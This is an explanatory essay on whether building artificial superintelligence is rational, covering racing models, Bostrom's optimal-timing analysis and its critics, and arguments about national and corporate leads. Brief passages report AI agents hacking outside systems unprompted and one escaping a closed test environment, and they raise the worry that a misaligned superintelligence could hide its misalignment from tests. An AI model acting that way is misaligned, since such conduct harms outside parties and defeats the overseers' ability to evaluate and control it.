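# Is the pursuit of artificial superintelligence rational, or driven by momentum?

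## What the question asks and what would count as a rational answer

Artificial superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but some of the world's most valuable companies are trying to, and the people who run them say publicly that it could end in catastrophe. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Two months earlier, in a leaked share prospectus, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned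 investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Outsiders often take this for hypocrisy or marketing. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who pointed to a long history of technology companies saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He may be right about some companies. But if the warnings are sincere, the harder question is whether someone who believes them could have good reason to go on building.

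As of December 2026, AI systems fall short of superintelligence, though by less than most people expected a few years ago. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field, and all three released new models in November, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *AI #195*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft has a team with superintelligence in its name and that Meta has renamed its research arm to emphasize the same goal. In China, the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies. AI has also proved the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But people still direct the work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that at OpenAI,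 more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and staff still chose what to research. Many developers, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, now ask for a slower pace.

### Superintelligence, racing and expected value

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of superintelligence, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). They use the definition they find least controversial, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a skilled person can do at a computer. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever distinguished the two in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), describing superintelligence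 as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

American official usage has since made this less clear. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". A White House programme to promote "super intelligence" may therefore be a technology competition for children. Some agencies have not followed the order, as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

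AI can also be dangerous without meeting this definition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that to be very useful or very dangerous, a system need only surpass humans at enough things, even if it is worse than them at others.

Racing means developing superintelligence as fast as possible to get there before a rival, and giving up some safety to do so. A company can work on superintelligence without racing if it is willing to arrive second or to wait.

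People usually judge a gamble like this by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Roussel and colleagues reduce a race between two states to three outcomes for each state: it wins safely, it loses safely (the rival finishes first and nothing goes wrong), or safety fails and both states are ruined. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and the risk of catastrophe in a race at 15%.

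To turn this into a sum, suppose that the rivals are equally strong, so that the other 85% splits evenly between winning and losing. Suppose too that a safe loss is worth 0.3, because the loser still gets some of the medicines and the growth. Write C for how bad the catastrophe is, in the same units. Then:

Expected value of racing = (0.425 × 1) + (0.425 × 0.3) − (0.15 × C) = 0.5525 − 0.15C

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, C is 1 and the race is worth about 0.40. If catastrophe is ten times as bad, the race is worth about −0.95. The value becomes negative when C rises above about 3.7. So two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how bad extinction would be.

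Even a positive expected value does not show that racing is the right choice, because the state has to compare it with the alternatives. Suppose both states hold back until they can build safely, and then have equal chances of being first. Each then has an expected value of (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65, which is higher than that of racing however small C is. However, this calculation leaves out any harm from the delay. Someone who expects to die before superintelligence can cure their disease would want that harm included.

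### Four meanings of "rational"

In the narrowest sense, the one game theorists use, a choice is rational if it serves the chooser's own goals. The states in Roussel and colleagues' model are rational in this sense because each plays the strategy that best serves its preferences, given what it expects the other to do. The preferences themselves don't have to be decent or wise.

In a second, more demanding sense, a choice is rational if it serves everyone's goals, including those of people who have no say in it. Critics who call the pursuit of superintelligence insane usually mean that it is irrational in this sense, so a chief executive who replies that his company had no better option does not address their criticism.

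The other two senses concern how people think. Someone may choose well given his beliefs but hold those beliefs because they are comfortable or profitable, so a third test is whether his beliefs track the evidence. A fourth is whether he is ready to change course when the evidence changes. Companies often claim to be ready. OpenAI, for example, says in *Our principles* that it is "prepared to update our positions as we learn more". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closer to demonstrating this readiness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He asks for a slowdown now because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. His reasons depend on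 evidence that could have turned out differently. He later writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe building was impossible, "we would stop", but he gives no threshold, which makes this promise harder to hold him to.

A single choice can pass one of these tests and fail another, and Pachocki's essay contains an example. OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because he believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. That is rational in the first sense for a company that wants to be at the frontier. But he stresses that he is not calling a great acceleration of research "the right collective action", so by his own account the policy may make sense for OpenAI and not for everyone.

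OpenAI's record on beliefs and readiness to change is mixed. Pachocki admits that the company's main method of monitoring its models, reading their written reasoning, is becoming less reliable, and he concludes that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His belief seems to follow the evidence. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. But Basu reports that a *New York Times* investigation found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

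### Who is deciding

Whether the pursuit is rational also depends on who is pursuing superintelligence. A researcher, a company, a state and humanity as a whole face different options, so the answer for one does not establish the answer for the others.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), said Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes the choice between leaving and staying in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms: exit, which gives the freedom to speak, and voice, which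 keeps access and influence. One resignation hardly changes when superintelligence arrives, so a researcher who thinks the whole enterprise is a mistake may do more good by staying and making one lab's work a little safer. But every colleague can reason the same way, so a lab could in principle stay fully staffed by people who would all vote to close it.

A chief executive has more power than that, but must also consider rivals. Umoh observes that the limits Amodei proposed in September depended on coordination across the industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. A state's rivals are other states. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the week Coxon resigned, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His argument is about national position, and it would apply equally to a government that considered the technology a threat.

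Humanity has an interest in the outcome, but nobody decides on its behalf. Its calculation also differs from each state's. In the example above, each state races mostly for the difference between winning (1) and losing (0.3). For the two states combined, a safe ending is worth 1.3 whichever of them wins, so racing gains them only an earlier date, in return for a 15% chance of ruin. Amodei would reject the premise that a safe ending is worth the same whoever wins. He holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and if he is right about what they would do with it, who wins matters to everyone.

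### A bet, a trap or momentum

There are three competing explanations for the pursuit of superintelligence. The first is that it is a justified bet, because the gains are large enough to outweigh a real chance of disaster. In 2023, the first reason OpenAI's founders gave for building the technology was that it would lead to a much better world. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

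The second explanation is a collective trap, in which each party chooses sensibly and all of them end up worse off. The same numbers can produce one. Keep C at 1 and assume that a state racing alone is sure to get there first unless catastrophe strikes, and that the risk is 15% whether one side races or both do. The expected values for one state are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
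| State holds back | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| State races | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.40 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 0.65 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the AI companies see their own position as one. Once C passes about 1.3, however, racing while the other side holds back is no longer better than mutual restraint, and the only remaining reason to race is the fear that the other side will.

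The third explanation is momentum, meaning that the project continues because of the commitments, interests and habits that have grown up around it, whether or not the original reasons still hold. Martin describes some likely sources. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in September to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown, and projections put AI investment at up to 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. He also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a conviction that somebody will build whatever can be built. Quartz reports that Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

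Large sums do not prove momentum, though. A company that builds superintelligence because it expects to profit is serving its own goals, which is rational in the narrow sense even if it may be reckless in the wider one. A sunk cost, by contrast, is money, time or reputation already spent that no present choice can recover. Because it is the same whichever option the decider takes, it cannot make one option better than another, and a forward-looking choice should ignore it.

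Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre that it cannot resell and needs $4 billion more to finish it. If the finished centre would earn $3 billion, the company should stop, and the $10 billion already spent is not a reason to continue. If it would earn $6 billion, the company should finish, because the project would then lose $8 billion overall, whereas stopping would lose $10 billion. Continuing after heavy spending is therefore not proof of error. Experiments can measure how often people make the wrong choice in such cases.

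The three explanations can all be true at once. OpenAI's founders gave two of them in consecutive paragraphs in 2023, before most of the money arrived. After describing a bet, they described a trap, saying that stopping superintelligence would be so hard, with costs falling and more builders joining every year, that "we have to get it right". A company might start because it likes the odds, speed up because a rival appears, and then find that its investors and staff depend on it continuing. The explanation can also differ between decision-makers at the same moment, with a government caught in a trap while a laboratory it relies on is making a bet.

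The explanations differ in what would make the builders stop. Someone making a bet should stop when the odds turn bad enough. Someone in the prisoner's dilemma above has no reason to stop merely because a rival does, since racing alone is still the better option, but should accept a deal that binds both sides. A project that runs on momentum would continue even if the odds turned bad or such a deal were on offer. Anthropic has recently taken two small steps without waiting for its rivals. It will let 14 days pass before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These steps show that Anthropic has at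 least some freedom to act alone. But a delay of a few weeks is a small enough sacrifice that a company in any of the three situations might accept it.

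## The case that people alive today gain from superintelligence even at high risk

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk is worth taking to develop superintelligence, judged by the interests of people alive today. He concludes that they would often do well to accept a high risk of extinction. Bostrom, a philosopher, has spent much of his career warning about human extinction, most famously in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so the conclusion surprised many of his readers.

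In this paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone does. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might live later, for another paper. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation. He doesn't define AGI and superintelligence precisely, because his argument doesn't depend on the exact boundary between them.

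### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence differs from Russian roulette, to which opponents often compare it, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play, while humanity has no safe option. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the patient faces a small risk of death every day, which adds up over time. Whether to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how long and how well the patient would live afterwards, and whether a better surgeon is likely to become available.

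His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People who faced that risk for ever, and never aged, would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

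(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%.

A smaller gain in lifespan lowers the acceptable risk considerably, but not to zero. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, launching it would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%. Someone who had only these two options and cared only about expected years of life would therefore accept the 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' race.

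### How long to wait for a safer launch

In practice people can also wait, and Bostrom's main model asks how long they should. Write m0 for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m1 for the rate afterwards (1/1400). The catastrophe probability is p0 if the launch happens today, and safety research cuts it by a fraction g each year. With g at 10%, a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. In continuous time this corresponds to a decay rate r = −ln(1 − g), so the risk at time t is p0 × e^(−rt). The expected years of life from a launch at time t are

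E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0 (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

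If g is 10%, r is about 0.105 and (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1) is about 5.37. For a starting risk of 20%, the bracket is 1.07 and its logarithm is 0.071. Dividing by 0.105 gives a best delay of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. For a starting risk of 50%, the bracket is 2.68 and the best delay is about 9.4 years.

The same equation gives the risk at which waiting should stop:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

In this case, people should launch once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, whatever the risk was at the start. If it starts at 50%, they should wait 9.4 years.

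The effect of waiting one more year shows why the best delay is so short. Suppose the risk is now 20%. During the year, one person in 40 dies and loses an 80% chance of 1,400 years of life, an average loss of 28 years for each person alive. Everyone else gains another year of ordinary life, so the net loss is about 27 years each. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years, or 1% of 1,400, so the extra year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by roughly two points. Progress of 10% a year would cut a 20% risk by two points, which is only just enough.

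In general, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than m0(1 − p) − m1, where p is the current risk. If a year of progress cuts the risk by a tenth, delay is worthwhile at a risk of 50%, because the risk falls by about 5 percentage points and the required fall is about 1.2. It is not worthwhile at a risk of 5%, because the risk falls by only half a point and the required fall is 2.3.

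The table gives the best delay for a range of starting risks and rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
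| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who recoded the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.) The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but reliably, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. The table has launches even at 95% risk with no progress, because waiting would not lower the risk and the only alternative is never to launch.

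A reader asked whether the delay would ever end, since people who reran the model each year might get the same answer every time. In this model it does end, because the risk keeps falling until it reaches the threshold. But Bostrom raises a related worry that the people in charge at any time will mostly be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group may have its own reasons to postpone the launch.

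Even under the model's assumptions, people would lose only a small share of their life expectancy by waiting much longer than these ideal delays. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting the ideal 8 months adds less than one year. Waiting five years would reduce life expectancy by about 26 years, or 2%, and would lower the risk to about 12%.

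### Discounting, better lives and the worst-off

Bostrom then adds assumptions that make the valuation of life more realistic. The next table shows the effect of adding each one to those above it, assuming the risk falls by 10% a year.

| What counts | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
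| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing returns to extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting here means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. It changes the results more than the table suggests. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much. In the choice between superintelligence now and never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore holds only if people care as much about a year of life in 3000 as about one next year.

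A better quality of life after launch makes the best launch date earlier again, but only up to a point, because people have to survive to enjoy it. With a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, no improvement in quality of life justifies launching at a risk above about 34%, because waiting improves the odds of survival. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, so that a higher discount rate shortens the best delay, since impatient people don't want to wait for something much better. If life after launch is twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, the best delay is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%.

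Diminishing returns mean that an extra decade matters more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Drawing on studies in health economics, Bostrom values a life of x quality-adjusted, discounted years in proportion to x^0.74. Doubling x then multiplies the value by only 1.67, so the coin toss is worth about 0.84 times as much as keeping the years one has. This favors more caution, though it adds less than two years to the wait in the table.

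Bostrom's last adjustment, which he doesn't quantify, gives extra weight to the people who are worst off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them won't live until the odds improve. Giving them priority therefore favors an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says their people still have fewer years left on average.

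Bostrom considers the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, the best launch date is considerably later, because the young have the most to lose from an early launch. He rejects it, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is evidence that very old people value life even under poor conditions, but it doesn't show how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren to live longer.

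### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far safety research has advanced at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, so he divides the timeline into a phase before a deployable system exists and a deliberate pause before launch. In the first phase, researchers have to work with weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over to the real one. During the pause, they can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. They will solve the easiest problems first, so progress should then slow.

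In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately, and research then cuts the risk at an annual rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. The risk falls to about 52% of its starting level in the first 16 months, but only to about 40% over the next five years. With the 3% discount rate and diminishing returns included, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, and 16 months for a starting risk of 20% or 50%. A 50% risk would still be about 26% at the end of the 16-month pause.

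If safety work goes fastest once the system exists, there is a case for reaching that stage sooner. In another scenario, AGI is five years away by default, and until then research cuts the risk by only 5% a year. If the starting risk is 20% or 50% and the decision-maker can speed up development, the best plan is to skip the five-year wait and then pause for 16 months. At a starting risk of 80%, it is better to take the full five years and then wait another 2.2 years. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before they deploy it. Amodei's view that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now rests on a similar idea about when safety work is most useful.

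In a further version, nobody knows how risky the system is, but tests provide some evidence. The risk might be anything from 1% to 99%, and the probability of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. The best plan is to decide when to launch based on test results rather than set a fixed date. Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the scenario with immediate AGI, it raises the average delay from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the five-year stretch of research goes twice as fast, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

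Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge will act on them. The tests also have to measure the right thing. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström criticises a remark by Amodei because a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, or even how intelligent it is. If so, test results could be least trustworthy in the very period that Bostrom expects to be most productive for safety. Bostrom's rates of progress are also assumptions, and real research may not move nearly that fast.

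### How much depends on the medical promise and the death rate

Bostrom wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. Raising it to a million years would only increase the launch threshold in the basic model from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be about 6%, and people facing a 20% risk should wait nearly eleven years instead of eight months.

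Average life expectancy also doesn't show who would get the treatments. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that they might reach only billionaires. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else got nothing, the average would rise by about four hours. Bostrom discusses at length who would prefer an early launch, but leaves aside most questions about how people would share the benefits.

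A less obvious problem is that the model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left to live, because real deaths come mostly in old age, while the model applies the same rate every year. At the real death rate, waiting another year when the risk is 20% is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about half a percentage point, rather than the two points the model requires. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay from a starting risk of 20% becomes about eleven years. A more careful calculation would make it a little shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

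Bostrom asked readers not to fixate on specific numbers, and this correction doesn't change his qualitative point that a delay leads to deaths and, at some level of risk, stops being worthwhile. But the correction does weaken his claim that the best delays are usually short.

Some critics think the choice is too narrow even with waiting included. One commenter argued that people could get large medical benefits from AI without building a superintelligence, and that each gain in wisdom or coordination would make a later launch safer. Bostrom partly agrees. In the paper, he says it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time if we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, since most people could then expect to still be alive. Another commenter replied that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is, although he models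 safety progress in great detail. That criticism seems fair, since he implicitly assumes no such breakthrough in the main tables. Bostrom answered that progress on longevity has been slow so far, and that if AI might speed it up, any pause should come as late as possible.

In the model, failure also means a quick death. Several commenters thought the powerful might use an obedient superintelligence to subjugate everyone else permanently, which could be worse than dying. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone, so the acceptable risk of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable risk of extinction.

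### Whether people alive today would take the bet

The most heated dispute was over the decision to count only existing people. One of the most persistent critics on LessWrong argued that this premise determines the answer in advance, so the modelling adds nothing. If humanity should gamble almost anything on making the current generation immortal, and only AI can do that, then it follows that humanity should gamble on AI. The critic added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of living for ever.

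The objection is right that the premise matters a great deal, but it overstates the case. Even if people accept the premise, the best choice can be anything from launching immediately to never launching, depending on the discount rate and the speed of safety research. But a small departure from the premise changes the result a great deal. The reader who found the misprint asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that safety research cuts by 10% a year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. None of the cases in Bostrom's basic table still favored an immediate launch.

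Someone who cares only about existing people also need not aim to maximise their years of life. Jan Kulveit made this point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, noting that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom argues that concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels concern for grandparents, which favours speed. But he doesn't include the wish for humanity to continue in this comparison, and he conceded that he had left it for a future analysis of extinction risk.

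Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, makes a similar complaint. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he regards overriding them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests as paternalism. He is also angry that the paper never mentions consent. His sharpest charge is that the sentence limiting the analysis to existing people is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom say he was only exploring one perspective, while readers take away an argument for speed.

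Bostrom replied to LessWrong critics in roughly that way. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the vote, and that it helps to work out separately what each theory implies. He added that governments, which spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, come closer to this view than to one that counts all possible future people equally. That is probably true of their budgets, but a government can neglect the year 2500 in its budget and still care whether anyone will be alive then.

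The paper's wording partly supports his critics. He told one of them that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. Yet the table containing that figure is titled "Acceptable AI-risk". In the conclusion, he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

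The exchange over the 97% began with a footnote in which the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The critic asked whether anyone would then kill 97% of people to give the other 3% 1,400-year lives. In the simple model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies rely on values that the model leaves out, so they also weaken the case for using its numbers to decide what people should accept.

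Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. It treats the launch date as something one person can set, but nobody has that control, and a badly run pause could do harm. This limits how far the companies now racing can rely on it. A company can follow the first half of the advice, moving quickly, without anyone's help. To follow the second half, it has to be able to stop once it has a working system, and Bostrom observes that only a few months separate the leading developers.

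## The case for building it because someone else would

Many developers defend building superintelligence on different grounds from Bostrom's. They assume that it will arrive whatever any single developer does, and that the only open question is who builds it. Sam Altman made this argument in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, a few months before they co-founded OpenAI. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.) Altman thought that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

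The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon even if this developer doesn't.
2. It matters greatly who builds it first.
3. This developer would handle it better than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. A developer with a lead can spend it on safety, by slowing down near the end until rivals have almost caught up.

Someone who accepts all four can wish that nobody would ever build superintelligence and still conclude that they should build it quickly. Fearing the technology more doesn't necessarily weaken this conclusion, because the more dangerous it seems, the more it matters who builds it first.

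The premise that somebody will build superintelligence is often stated as a claim that its arrival is inevitable. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's encounter with powerful AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". The argument requires only that the next developer be so close behind that one developer's withdrawal would hardly change the date. In the same essay, Amodei criticises the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. The belief that someone will build superintelligence can also be self-fulfilling, because each developer who acts on it becomes the "someone else" whom rivals cite as their reason to build.

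### Getting there before China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the classic version of this argument for nations in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027. Huge numbers of copies could then compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and superintelligence would follow. He thought it would give its holder a lead large enough to dominate every rival. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far more modern weapons destroyed a very large Iraqi army while suffering few losses. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence might open a comparable gap. He argued that a dictatorship that got there first could make its rule permanent, so the United States and its allies had to beat China.

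Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously and expected the most dangerous period to be the months in which AI was rapidly improving itself. He argued that the United States would have to rush through that period if its lead were only two months, but that a two-year lead would give it time to stop and deal with problems, and to offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. He wanted much tighter security at the laboratories because a rival that stole a finished model would immediately erase the lead.

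American policy has since adopted the idea of a race, but little of the plan for using the lead. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. On a government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration says the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win. Whoever builds the largest "ecosystem", it says, "will set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards". Those would be reasons to want a large AI industry even if superintelligence never arrived. The measures listed include faster permits for data centres, exports of American chips and models to allies, and the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science across 15 federal agencies. Nothing on the site resembles Aschenbrenner's idea that the winner should slow down before the end.

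The administration's main step on safety is an accord that it signed with six AI companies in September 2026, on the day it renamed AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on that occasion, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The United States has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. Audits and a hotline may well make the race less dangerous, but they don't oblige anyone to slow down.

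A country can also gain a lead by holding its rival back. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei's estimate that China was several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced AI chips. He saw no reason to give its industry "a giant boost" in the critical period. Restricting chip sales, unlike building faster, lengthens the lead without bringing superintelligence closer. Someone who wants a lead only to gain time for safety work should therefore prefer export controls to acceleration, at least until the controls provoke China into making its own chips sooner.

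### A safer company at the front

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Amodei's explanation of why is the best-known version of this argument from an AI company. He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic set out to build it carefully and succeed commercially, so that other companies would have to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

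The "race to the top" is supposed to work by example. Many people take the phrase to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, which Amodei says is wrong. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and its good practices attract staff whom its rivals also want. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

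On this account, a lead is useful mainly for influencing other companies. Amodei says that Anthropic can push them to improve even from behind, though less strongly. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks his company's record shows that the strategy works on balance, but he doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals or how much safer it has made them, so a reader who doubts him has little to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but barely argues for it.

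Others question whether Anthropic is the better actor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's worries are sincere, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. It has had two profitable quarters in a row and talks of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf wants regulation to set the pace because he thinks a handful of companies competing for customers and investors is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Amodei does ask for government involvement, but his proposals would also suit the leading company. He says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, but a slowdown that kept every company in its current position might appeal less to one in second place.

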